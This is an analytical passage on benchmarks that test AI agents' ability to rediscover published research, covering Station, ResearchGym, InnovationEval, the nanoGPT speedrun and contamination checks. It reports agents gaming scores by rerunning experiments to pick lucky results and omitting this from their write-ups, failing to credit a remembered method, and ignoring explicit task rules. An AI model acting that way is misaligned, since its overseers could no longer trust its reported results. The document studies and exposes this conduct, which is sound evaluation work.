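The final 200 rounds added almost nothing to the average. Either the agents had found what they could by round 100, or they spent the later rounds on work outside the source papers. One of the planning paper's authors thought that most of the agents' other proposals dwelt on minor details, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

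### Causes, two-directional planning and abrupt forgetting

Each list of sub-discoveries has three groups. The right-hand column gives the highest average that any comparison system reached in that group.

| Task | Group of findings | Station | Best comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Probing for future moves | 99.1 | 52.8 |
| Planning | How plans form and change | 63.9 | 8.3 |
| Planning | Causal interventions | 60.5 | 0 |
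| Low-rank structure | Low rank across sequences | 100 | 97.2 |
| Low-rank structure | Relations that carry over | 92.6 | 13.9 |
| Low-rank structure | Use for prediction or generation | 18.5 | 5.6 |
| Memory | Gradual forgetting, linear networks | 60.5 | 33.3 |
| Memory | Abrupt forgetting, nonlinear networks | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Memory | Trade-offs under limited capacity | 53.7 | 0 |

The near-perfect scores for low rank across sequences mean little, because the agents were asked whether language-model outputs have low-rank structure and only had to confirm it. Station's real advantage on this task is in the second group, where its agents followed up the first result by asking whether the relations between texts hold for new continuations. They seldom went on to use those relations to predict or generate text, although the question mentions both. On average, one run recovered half of the findings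 in that group and another recovered none.

On the planning task, the agents found the network's representations of future moves in nearly every run. They did not find that the network plans in two directions at once, extending routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Bush and colleagues noticed this by drawing the decoded plan on the board at successive moments. Even a high probe accuracy score would not show it.

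The agents also had trouble using the representations to change the network's behaviour. No run averaged more than two of the three intervention findings, at round 100 or at round 300, which suggests that there was one requirement no run could meet. The most likely one is the requirement to use specially designed levels with both a short and a long route. An agent that steered the network in ordinary levels would have good evidence of a causal effect but still not meet this requirement.

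Abrupt forgetting was the largest gap. In the memory task, agents often tried to improve the networks' recall when capacity was limited, which Du and Chung suggest was because recall can be measured. This led them to some of the trade-offs, but not to an explanation of how a nonlinear network discards old inputs. At round 100, the average for this group was 25.9% and one run had reached 59.3%, but by round 300 no run was above 14.8%. Either later experiments changed the agents' conclusions, or the agents had more material to choose from for the final report and left the finding out.

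### Experiment time, tokens and instructions

Du and Chung matched the systems on experiment time, the total hours their experiments ran. Station averaged about 44 hours on planning, 18 on low-rank structure and 64 on memory. Each comparison system continued until it had used at least as many hours as Station, and one Codex run on the planning task used 300 hours.

The comparison did not control for how much text the models wrote. An appendix gives the output in tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Codex wrote 1.8 to 4.3 million tokens per run, well below Station's 5.8 to 11.0 million. AI Scientist-v2 wrote 5.3 to 60.7 million, and on the memory task it always wrote at least four times as much as Station. The shortened Station runs allow a fairer comparison with Codex. By round 100, Station's agents had written 2.5 to 4.0 million tokens and used less experiment time than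 any comparison run, yet they had recovered 61.2% of the findings. So greater output does not explain Station's lead. These figures leave out the text that models read, which could be considerable in Station, where an agent's working context can grow to about 300,000 tokens.

The difference in instructions is a more serious problem for the comparison. Du and Chung adapted the Codex prompt from one that OpenAI had used for a famous problem in graph theory. It requires evidence and "a bounded empirical claim", criticism of the conclusions by other agents, and a final report that includes failed approaches and limitations. Station's report writer has instructions to cover the research comprehensively and present the strongest findings without unnecessary hedging. The test counts findings and ignores extra claims, so the Codex prompt is a handicap, though it is unlikely to account for the whole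 gap. On the planning task, Du and Chung attribute the comparison systems' failures to choosing unsuitable things to probe for early on, which spoiled the later analyses.

AI Scientist-v2 is also an older design, from April 2025. Ha (2026), who co-wrote the AI Scientist-v2 paper, has since presented a system in *The Agentic Scientist* that uses newer coding agents at every step. Ha lists a narrow range of ideas and the short-sighted pursuit of higher scores as weaknesses of fully autonomous research agents. Du and Chung's results are therefore weak evidence of how Station would compare with the best scaffolds of late 2026.

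### Removing both mechanisms

To test whether the Supervisor and Meta Reflection help, Du and Chung removed both and ran the planning task three more times. Recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, with a marked drop for the intervention findings. Agents without the two mechanisms tended to keep probing for new concepts instead of using the ones they had already found.

The experiment removed both mechanisms at once, so it cannot separate their effects. It also freed the GPT-5.5 agent to do research instead of supervising, and ended the regular advice that the Gemini and Claude agents had received from GPT-5.5. The drop might come from losing the enforced commitment, the review, or a second model's opinion. A version in which each agent reviewed its own work with its own model would have helped to distinguish these causes.

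Du and Chung's evidence from the agents' behaviour is weaker. The average project lasted 67.0 rounds with the two mechanisms and 55.5 without them. A rule against changing topic for 60 rounds would produce that difference whether or not it improved the research. After 71.7% of the 92 reviews, the agent's next experiments deepened or checked its existing line of work, but there is no comparable figure for agents without reviews.

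One case shows more directly how a review can help. An agent had been analysing how the Sokoban network keeps track of walls and corridors, which never move and have little to do with planning. The review pointed this out, and the agent applied the same analysis to the boxes.

Even without the two mechanisms, Station recovered three times as much of the planning paper as the best comparison system, which recovered 19.2%. Most of its lead must come from something else, perhaps the mix of models, the archive, the coding assistant or the freedom to pursue several directions at once. Du and Chung do not attribute the lead to the decentralised design, because the systems differ in too many other ways.

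### Three tasks and a shared author

The published standard error of Station's 62.7% average is 2.8 points, but it covers only the variation between runs of the same task. Because the three task scores are far apart, treating the tasks as a sample of possible papers gives a standard error of about 10 points. Even that assumes the three papers are typical, but they are all studies of how neural networks work, with experiments small enough to repeat many times.

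Some of the models' training data may also have included the findings. The models' knowledge cutoffs run from January 2025 to January 2026, and the planning and low-rank papers came out in April and October 2025. Early work on the third subject was also available. *The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs* (Sharma, 2025), a student thesis from June 2025, already extends the same theory to recurrent networks.

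Stephen Chung, one of Station's two authors, also co-wrote the planning paper, so he knew its answers while helping to design the environment and the list of sub-discoveries. He and Du fixed the list before the runs, so they could not fit it to what the agents found, and the published instructions for the Supervisor and the reviews contain nothing specific to Sokoban. Still, Station had its highest score and widest lead on the planning task, which is also the only task on which Du and Chung tested the two mechanisms. Without that task, Station's average falls to 56.2%, against 21.8% for the best comparison system.

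## Matching the gain of a published method

Station's final reports had to contain the source papers' own findings. An agent has more freedom when the held-out result is a method, as in ResearchGym and InnovationEval, because it earns credit for any idea that raises the score, even one the human authors never considered.

### The share of the gain recovered

To find how much of a published improvement an agent has matched, divide the agent's improvement over the baseline by the source paper's improvement over the same baseline:

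share of the gain recovered = (agent − baseline) / (source paper − baseline)

Suppose a published method raises accuracy from 41.2% to 48.8%, a gain of 7.6 percentage points. An agent that reaches 43.1% has gained 1.9 points, so its share of the published gain is 1.9/7.6, or 25%. An agent that ends at 40.0% has scored below the baseline, and its share is −16%. One that reaches 50.0% has outperformed the published method, with a share of 116%. The formula also works when lower scores are better, because both differences change sign.

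Garikaparthi and colleagues compare tasks in ResearchGym using a simpler measure, the agent's score divided by the source paper's score. This ratio can make a weak result look strong. In the example, the agent at 43.1% would get 0.88, but the unmodified baseline would already get 0.84.

The share of the gain recovered is unstable when the published gain is small. If a method improved accuracy by 3.6 points, a one-point difference due to chance would change the share by 28 percentage points. The share also depends on the baseline, since a weak baseline makes most of the gain easy to recover.

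### ResearchGym

ResearchGym, released in February 2026, has five tasks, each built from a paper that a 2025 conference had singled out for special recognition.

| The agent's problem | Measure of success |
|---|---|
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens that suit a language model | F1 on tasks such as recognising named materials |
| Matching images with text when the queries differ from the training data | Share of correct matches retrieved |
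| Explaining which parts of a time series led to a model's prediction | Three measures of how good the explanation is |
| Learning new classes of images without forgetting earlier ones | Accuracy |
| Training a reinforcement learning agent on generated past experience | Average reward |

Garikaparthi and colleagues removed each paper's method from its code, then checked that the remaining code ran and contained no hint of the removed method. The agent receives this code, a short description of the research goal, the constraints, and a results table with a blank row for the agent's own method. It can run the grading script at any time.

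The five tasks divide into 39 sub-tasks, which are usually different datasets or settings in which the source paper tested its method. Each task has one primary sub-task, which the agent should prioritize. On the materials task, for example, the agent has 12 sub-tasks, 12 hours and $10 to spend on calls to its language model.

Garikaparthi and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 three times on each task. It beat the baselines in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends from almost zero to about 32%. On average, the agent produced valid results for only 26.5% of the sub-tasks, so it often had no score to compare. Its results stopped improving after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe agents that gave up on experiments too soon, managed their time badly, relied too heavily on weak ideas and lost track of experiments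 running in parallel.

The one successful run, on the time-series task, also beat the source paper's result, so its share of the gain was above 100%. That task was the only one of the five from an ICML "spotlight" paper. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between their occasional best results and their usual ones.

An occasional success is more useful here than on a FIRE-Bench question, because the numerical score shows which run to keep. Someone could run the agent 15 times, at $10 to $20 per run, and keep only the best result. But the agents in ResearchGym were built on models from 2025, and each run had at most a day on one processor. InnovationEval tested newer models with a far larger budget.

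### Self-Distillation Policy Optimization

InnovationEval withholds Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method for post-training, the stage in which developers improve a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026) introduced the method.

Reinforcement learning is a common approach to post-training in which the model attempts a problem and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Hübotter and colleagues compare their method to the standard one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer a reward, often 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if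 its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is 0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. Every token in a wrong answer gets the same −0.25, even if the answer is a program with 50 good lines and one bad one. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Often there is more information available than a single number. A program that crashes produces an error message, which may name the faulty line and the input that caused the crash. SDPO uses this information as follows:

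1. The model writes several answers to a question. In this role, Hübotter and colleagues call it the student.
2. A program checks the answers and returns feedback, such as an error message. If one of the answers is correct, it serves as feedback for the failed ones.
3. The same model, now called the self-teacher, receives the question together with the feedback. It does not write a new answer. It goes through the student's original answer and computes how likely each token is in light of the feedback.
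4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the self-teacher's.
5. The cycle repeats with the updated model.

The advantage now differs from token to token:

advantage = log [ P(token | question, feedback, answer so far) / P(token | question, answer so far) ]

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6, and the probability falls to 0.1 with the feedback in the context, the advantage is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, so training makes that token less likely. If the feedback doesn't change a token's probability, the token's advantage is zero.

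Hübotter and colleagues give the example of a model asked for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote a correct function and received the feedback "Don't include n." The self-teacher had not seen a corrected version, but its probabilities differed noticeably from the student's at only a few tokens, where the answer needed to change.

In step 4, training adjusts only the student, because otherwise the self-teacher could drift towards the student and ignore the feedback. To make training more stable, Hübotter and colleagues also base the self-teacher on a slowly changing version of the model. The extra computation is small, since a model can evaluate an existing answer much faster than it can write one.

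On LiveCodeBench v6, a collection of competitive programming problems, SDPO brought the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. The worked example above uses these figures. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was whether an answer was right, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO averaged 66.6%.

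SDPO's gain over GRPO varied a good deal between subjects. After five hours of training on chemistry questions, Olmo3-7B-Instruct reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. But in three of the ten combinations of model and subject, SDPO scored lower than GRPO. The share of SDPO's gain that an agent achieves therefore depends heavily on which combination the test's designers choose.

SDPO is a good target for a rediscovery test because it needs little new code and builds on known techniques. Hübotter and colleagues point out that a programmer can implement it by replacing the advantages in an existing GRPO program. Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's probabilities, is an old technique, and developers had already applied it to the student's own answers with a stronger model as teacher. SDPO's new step was to use the student itself, shown the feedback, as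 the teacher.

### InnovationEval

Owen and Bye report how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did on this task. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each worked in a sandbox with no internet access and had to develop a novel post-training technique that scored better than a strong existing baseline. The agent had to come up with the ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

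Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour on one graphics processor. In the SDPO paper, each training run on science questions took about six hours on four processors, or about 24 GPU-hours. At that rate, each agent could do about 125 runs.

Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's gain. Fable 5's technique did not improve on the baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the gain on a generous reading and 15% after adjustment. This improvement seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to, so it is poor evidence that Sol can invent a new one.

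Part of the adjustment is for training time. Sol's method made training much slower, and a model that trains for longer will often score higher whatever the method. In the SDPO paper, for example, Qwen3-8B trained with ordinary GRPO reached 65.9% on chemistry after one hour and 74.5% after five. A method that took five times as long per step could appear to gain 8.6 points over GRPO without being any better. Owen and Bye therefore compared scores after similar amounts of training time.

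The 15% also counts only the part of Sol's result that was within the task's scope, and Owen and Bye exclude improvements that came from repeating runs. Both agents had repeatedly trained nearly identical versions of their models, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Suppose a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point across runs. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, which would look like 20% of a published gain of 7.6 points.

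According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models recognised that their repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Its final write-up mentioned these runs only briefly and for only some of the measures, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also gave long descriptions of new mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye think the repeated runs were probably reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by means its designers did not intend. They leave open how much of the agents' behaviour was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

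Repeating an experiment is normally good practice, but the agents distorted their results by keeping the best one. Reporting the average of the runs, or retesting the chosen version with new random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), would have removed most of the distortion. Neither agent did this, so Owen and Bye had to check each result by hand, which they say makes agents less useful for research.

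Owen and Bye tested whether the missing idea was the main obstacle by giving Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper in a separate trial. Fable 5 still scored below the original result, as did newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training. So at least some of the shortfall comes from difficulty carrying out the idea. This kind of trial can also estimate how much of the shortfall comes from each cause. If an agent recovered 15% of a gain on its own and 60% when given the paper, 45 points of the shortfall would be due to not having the idea, and the remaining 40 would be due to problems carrying it out.

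InnovationEval has only one target so far, and Owen and Bye present their results as preliminary. They conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### The nanoGPT optimizer experiment

Two months earlier, the same two models had a very different outcome in another test. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, describes 153 runs in which agents built on 18 models tried to speed up the training of a small language model with 124 million parameters. The score was the number of training steps the small model needed to reach a loss of 3.28, where loss is a measure of prediction error.

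Programmers have competed on this problem for some time in a public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun. The agents worked on a version in which most of the progress comes from the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters at each step. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. They had no internet access and did not receive the record-holding code, but they knew a better method existed.

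Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, so its share of the gain was (3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600), or 81.7%. The table shows results for some other models. The shares after 24 hours are calculated from the step counts that Prime Intellect published.

| Model | Share after 24 hours | Best steps | Best share | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 40.6% | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 35.5% | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
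| Kimi K3 | 23.9% | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 15.9% | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 ran for longer than the others, but it was already ahead after one day. Prime Intellect found that Fable 5 and Opus 5 led whether it gave the models equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of text to write.

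These results are better than typical ones, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one after about 24 hours. Two runs of the same model in the same scaffold differed by about 54 steps at that point, or 8% of the gap to the record. Choosing runs this way raises the scores, but by too little to explain Fable 5's lead over most of the other models.

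The percentages also depend on how the gap is defined. The baseline had qualified for the public leaderboard at 3,250 steps but needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own check. If the human record also needed 40 more steps to pass, Fable 5's share would rise to 87%.

Changes in the human record have a much larger effect on the share. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that an agent using Opus 4.7 had reached 2,930 steps when the best human result was 2,990. Measured from the August baseline, that is 120% of the human gain. By August the human record was 2,600, so Kimi K3's result, also 2,930 steps, was only 52% of the human gain. A source paper's result is fixed, so shares from tests such as InnovationEval are easier to compare over time.

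### Small improvements and a single new idea

The table sets the two tests side by side.

| | InnovationEval | nanoGPT experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One published method | A record that combines many improvements |
| Instruction | Develop a novel technique | Reach the target loss in as few steps as possible |
| Computing power | 3,000 GPU-hours per agent | About 1,670 GPU-hours for Fable 5's best run |
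| Guard against noise | Human review of the submissions | Average of eight runs with fixed seeds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35%, or 15% after adjustment | 35.9% |
| Fable 5 | No gain | 81.7% |

Sol's results are fairly similar on a generous reading, so most of the contrast comes from Fable 5. One model's failure on one target could be partly bad luck. A shortage of computing power is unlikely to explain it, because Fable 5 had nearly twice as much in InnovationEval.

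However, the agent could run far more experiments per hour in the nanoGPT task. In May, Prime Intellect's agents did about 10,000 training runs in 14,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4 GPU-hours per run. The SDPO paper's runs on science questions took about 17 times as long. An agent that can test an idea in minutes has time to try many ideas that fail, and can measure the random variation before it trusts a result.

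The nanoGPT record is also easier to approach gradually. Useful changes include better learning-rate schedules, limits on the size of the parameters and their updates, and averaging the parameters near the end of training. Each may save a few dozen training steps, and an agent can keep what works and build on it. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. One late retest saved 31 steps, or 4.5% of the gap. SDPO's gain depends mostly on one idea, and there may be no similar series of small gains leading up to it.

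Familiarity with the required methods is another likely cause. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs, and the successful ingredients all resembled ones in the published literature. Almost every model found the same ideas, but the better models differed in how they tested them, for example by repeating borderline experiments and retrying ideas that had failed under an earlier setup. In InnovationEval, known methods gave Sol a small improvement, but reaching SDPO's score probably required something that neither model had read about.

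Agents can still score low when the ideas are familiar and the experiments are quick. Prime Intellect cites a similar test, NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents had about 2.7 days on eight processors and recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months. In 2025, Zhao found in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* that agents had trouble reproducing known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints.

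The rules on noise may also have helped Fable 5. To claim a record in the nanoGPT task, an agent had to train its model eight times with seeds it could not change. A separate program accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the official 3.28. A recipe that was not good enough had roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. Prime Intellect introduced such rules after agents in earlier experiments passed its statistical test by exploiting the number of runs. An automated monitor then produced hundreds of hourly reports and found no cheating. In InnovationEval, Fable 5 spent part of its budget trying to get lucky results, and stricter rules might have led it to run more useful experiments.

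*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides further evidence that agents experiment well on clearly defined problems. Each model designs experiments and interprets the results for one of eight fixed research problems, while a separate agent writes all the code so that coding ability does not affect the comparison. Opus 5.5, the strongest of 20 models, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

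That result fits the nanoGPT experiment better than InnovationEval, but it doesn't contradict InnovationEval. Fable 5 had to write and debug its own training code in InnovationEval, and its failure even when given the SDPO paper suggests that this was an obstacle. Opus 5.5 is also newer than Fable 5. Giving Opus 5.5 the InnovationEval task would be one way to compare the two tests, but a high score would be hard to interpret if SDPO was in its training data.

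## Keeping the published result out of the model's reach

In any rediscovery test, an agent can score as well by remembering the answer as by working it out. Designers therefore prefer source papers published after the model's knowledge cutoff and try to stop the agent from finding the answer during the test.

### Cutoff dates and publication dates

The cutoff a developer announces usually describes the text used in the first and longest stage of training. Later stages, which teach the model to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools, may include some newer material. GPT-5's cutoff is 30 September 2024, but OpenAI released the model in August 2025, so its later training could have included a finding from early 2025.

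The opposite error is also possible, because a model may know little about the last months before its announced cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date up to which a model knows a given source. To estimate it, they measured how well a model predicted the text of the same documents in versions from different dates, and took the date of the best-predicted version. The effective cutoff often differed from the announced one, partly because recent web crawls contain many old copies of pages.

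The effective cutoff is only a rough guide for a rediscovery test. It shows which period is best represented in a model's knowledge, but a single later document in the training data can contain the held-out result. A more direct check is to ask the model about the source paper without tools. Correct details that it could not have guessed are good evidence of contamination. A failure to answer is weaker evidence of a clean test, since a model may use information in its work that it does not produce when asked.

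The publication date can also be misleading, because machine learning researchers usually post a preprint months before a conference publishes the paper, and they may give talks about the work before that. Some conferences also make submissions public during review. ICLR, which accepted all three of Station's source papers, posts anonymous submissions online within weeks of its deadline.

In their work on Station, Du and Chung acknowledge that some of their models may have seen the planning paper, but they date it by its formal publication. The paper was submitted to ICLR 2025, whose submissions became public in October 2024, before the earliest of the models' cutoffs. The other two papers were submitted to ICLR 2026 and were public by late 2025, before the latest cutoff. So none of the three papers is safely out of reach of every model. Since the agents share their results, one model that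 knows a finding could pass it on to the rest.

A careful designer would date each paper by its first public version, in any form, and use only papers that appeared at least several months after the model's training cutoff.

### Web search, supplied code and other models

Even if the model has never seen the source paper, an agent with web access can search for it. The question it receives often resembles the paper's title or abstract, so one search may find it.

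Limiting the search to pages from before a certain date lets the agent read earlier work, but it can still leak the result. Search engines often date a page by when it first appeared, even if its owner has changed it since. A code repository created in 2024 may describe a 2025 result, and an old article may link to newer ones in its margin. The ranking of search results also reflects what people later found important. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of leak in tests where models predict events that have already happened. A fixed collection of documents saved before the source paper appeared is safer.

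Supplied code can also reveal the answer. Researchers often release their method and baselines together, and deleting the main function may leave a setting, comment, test or version history entry that names the method. Garikaparthi and colleagues checked for such traces when they prepared the ResearchGym tasks.

The agent could also learn the published result from another language model. Many FIRE-Bench tasks require it to send prompts to models such as GPT-4o, and no technical barrier stops it from asking one of them what researchers have found about the question. If that model has a later training cutoff than the agent, the result must have been published after the later cutoff to be out of reach.

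The main remedies differ in what they rely on.

| Remedy | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent not to look up the paper | FIRE-Bench | Depends on the agent's compliance |
| Blocking particular web pages | PaperBench | Misses copies, summaries and discussions elsewhere |
| Removing internet access | Station, InnovationEval, the nanoGPT experiment | Also cuts off legitimate reading, and leaves the model's memory intact |

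Wang and colleagues relied on instructions to keep agents away from the source papers. They considered a blocklist but could not impose one on commercial agents such as Claude Code and Codex, whose browsing tools they do not control. They inspected the agents' logs and reported seeing no attempts to retrieve the papers.

That is reassuring about those runs, but it is weak evidence about future ones. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring, how often to seek reviews and how long their paper could be, so an agent may also ignore a ban on searching. Designers who allow web access need at least to search every log for the published paper's title, author names and distinctive phrases.

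Removing internet access is the most reliable of these options, but it makes the task less like real research. Human researchers read constantly, and an agent without access to the literature may waste time on ideas that others have already ruled out. FIRE-Bench agents would also still need to query the models they study. The designers could allow this by routing all traffic through a program that accepts only experimental queries to those models and logs them.

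### FIRE-Bench before and after the cutoff

If agents were mostly remembering answers, they should do better on papers from before their model's cutoff. Wang and colleagues tested this for the two OpenHands agents, using cutoffs of 1 June 2024 for o4-mini and 30 September 2024 for GPT-5. They compared tasks within each level of difficulty, because older papers might have been easier. The table shows the average F1 scores, with the number of tasks in brackets.

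| Difficulty | o4-mini, before | o4-mini, after | GPT-5, before | GPT-5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

Among the hard tasks, both agents did better on the later papers, and the other rows are mixed. Wang and colleagues found no strong sign of contamination, but they note that the groups are small and the cutoffs approximate.

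GPT-5's fall from 44.5 to 23.1 on medium tasks is the result that fits this conclusion least well, because contamination would produce exactly this pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fall may be due to high variance and small samples. The standard error of the difference is about 12 points, so the data are compatible with no effect. They are also compatible with an effect of 40 points, which would mean that memory accounts for most of the score on the earlier papers.

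The sorting of the tasks is another problem. The table counts 13 medium and 10 hard tasks, but the paper's final difficulty ratings list 12 and 11. Some papers are also on the wrong side of o4-mini's cutoff. The published average for easy tasks after the cutoff matches the individual scores only if it includes *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, whose preprint appeared in May 2023, a year before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues seem to have sorted this paper by its conference date.

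Readers can use the paper's individual task scores to redo the comparison with the final difficulty ratings and the date of each study's first preprint. They can also make the comparison for Codex, which Wang and colleagues left out of this analysis although it too used GPT-5.

| Difficulty | OpenHands, o4-mini: before | After | OpenHands, GPT-5: before | After | Codex, GPT-5: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
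| Easy | 52.8 (5) | 31.6 (2) | 61.8 (6) | 61.6 (1) | 60.9 (6) | 72.7 (1) |
| Medium | 31.9 (5) | 32.3 (7) | 44.3 (7) | 29.8 (5) | 46.2 (7) | 53.1 (5) |
| Hard | 26.6 (4) | 19.4 (7) | 21.9 (5) | 22.5 (6) | 16.8 (5) | 24.4 (6) |

The Codex columns are the best evidence against contamination as the cause of GPT-5's fall. Any memorized results would be stored in GPT-5 itself, so they should help in both scaffolds. Yet Codex scored higher on the later papers than on the earlier ones at every level of difficulty. Most of OpenHands's drop on medium tasks came from two later papers. On the one about whether reasoning models can recognize their own hallucinations, OpenHands scored zero in all three runs, while Codex averaged 54.3. On the one about whether models can request missing information, OpenHands scored 22.2 and Codex 73.2. If OpenHands had matched Codex on these two tasks, its average for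 the later medium tasks would have been 50.8, higher than for the earlier ones.

For o4-mini, the new sorting weakens Wang and colleagues' case. Its apparent advantage on later hard papers becomes a disadvantage of about seven points, and the gap on easy tasks widens. There are only two later easy tasks, so the wider gap could easily be chance. On one of them, a study of whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reached their answers, o4-mini scored 20.5 and GPT-5 61.6 in the same scaffold. The study came out after both cutoffs, so o4-mini's low score probably reflects its weaker ability.

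Including papers from just before the cutoff in the earlier group also makes contamination harder to detect. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, a study of when step-by-step reasoning helps language models, counts as "before" for GPT-5, but its preprint appeared only 12 days before the cutoff, so the training data could have contained little discussion of it.

Wang and colleagues also ran the comparison on all 40 tasks. GPT-5's score on medium tasks fell much less, from 38.6 to 31.7, and its score on hard tasks rose from 18.2 to 22.5. Even with the ten added tasks from other fields, the groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

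The scores make it unlikely that GPT-5 owed most of its success to memory, but they do not rule out a moderate benefit. They also cannot show whether agents found the results through web searches, because nearly all of the source papers were online when the agents ran, and an agent could have looked up a 2025 paper as easily as one from 2023. The only evidence about web searches is the inspection of the logs.

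### Whether memory is enough

Wang and colleagues also argue that memory would not be enough to pass the test. An agent that has seen the source paper still has to write working code, run it and draw conclusions from the output.

The FIRE-Bench task asks agents to base their conclusions on their own data, but the score does not enforce this because the judge model does not check whether the data support the conclusions. Suppose an agent remembers that accuracy follows a U-shaped curve, runs a small and noisy experiment, and reports a U. It would get the same score as an agent that established the curve properly. An agent that already expected a U might also have seen one in the data that another agent reported as only a mild rebound.

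Remembering the paper would also help most with planning, where Wang and colleagues find that most of the agents' errors originate. In the racial-bias task, for example, an agent that remembered the paper would know to remove every mention of race before adding a label. Requiring agents to write and run code therefore gives limited protection against contamination, since most of them could already do that.

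On the other hand, OpenHands with GPT-5 scored zero on the racial-bias task, although the study's preprint appeared eight months before the model's cutoff. If the study was in GPT-5's training data, the model either did not retain the design or did not use it. A model trained on trillions of words may retain little of a single paper on a narrow subject. Famous results are more of a concern. *Lost in the Middle* gave its name to a widely discussed problem, and a model could learn the paper's conclusion from hundreds of other papers.

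Du and Chung are stricter and count a sub-discovery only if it has supporting evidence. They give this as one reason memory alone cannot explain Station's results, and add that prompting the models directly did not recover most of the findings. The rule prevents an agent from getting credit for reciting a result, but a remembered result could still guide it to the right experiment, which would then produce real evidence.

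The comparison with AI Scientist-v2 is more informative. It ran on the same three models as Station's agents and recovered far fewer findings. Both systems had access to whatever those models remembered, so contamination is unlikely to explain Station's lead. Contamination could still have raised Station's score if Station was better at drawing out what the models remembered.

### Models that had already learned about SDPO

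InnovationEval describes an apparent case of contamination. While Owen and Bye were finishing their study, new models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Owen and Bye gave them the same task and found evidence that the models had memorised details of the paper's method.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO. Its write-up did not mention SDPO or any earlier source for the method. But while implementing the method, it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Owen and Bye conclude that its score came mostly from memory.

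Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments gave negative results. It then presented a different change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score. None of these models fully matched the original result, which partly supports Wang and colleagues' argument. When the target is a method, knowing the idea still leaves a lot of work, and the final score depends on a trained model that the designers can test.

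A grader who looked only at scores would have ranked GPT-6 Astra's contaminated run as the best rediscovery so far. A grader who also read the write-up would have found a method that looked new, with no source given. A search term in the log revealed the contamination, but another model might not have run that search. Contamination is even harder to spot when the target is a finding, because a correct statement of the finding looks the same whether the agent remembered it or worked it out.

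The SDPO preprint appeared in January 2026, and Owen and Bye published their results that October. Less than nine months after the preprint, the task had stopped measuring invention for the newest models. It remains valid for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and anyone can still use it to compare models of that generation. But it can no longer show whether models are getting better at inventing methods, because a newer model might score higher by remembering the paper. A model that does so is doing something closer to replication, except that the paper is in its memory instead of its instructions.

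A designer who wants to track progress needs a steady supply of new source papers and a way to compare scores across papers of different difficulty. One approach is to give each new task to an older model as well as the latest ones. If all the models predate the source paper, its presence in training data can't explain the differences between their scores. Owen and Bye plan to repeat their method with new targets.

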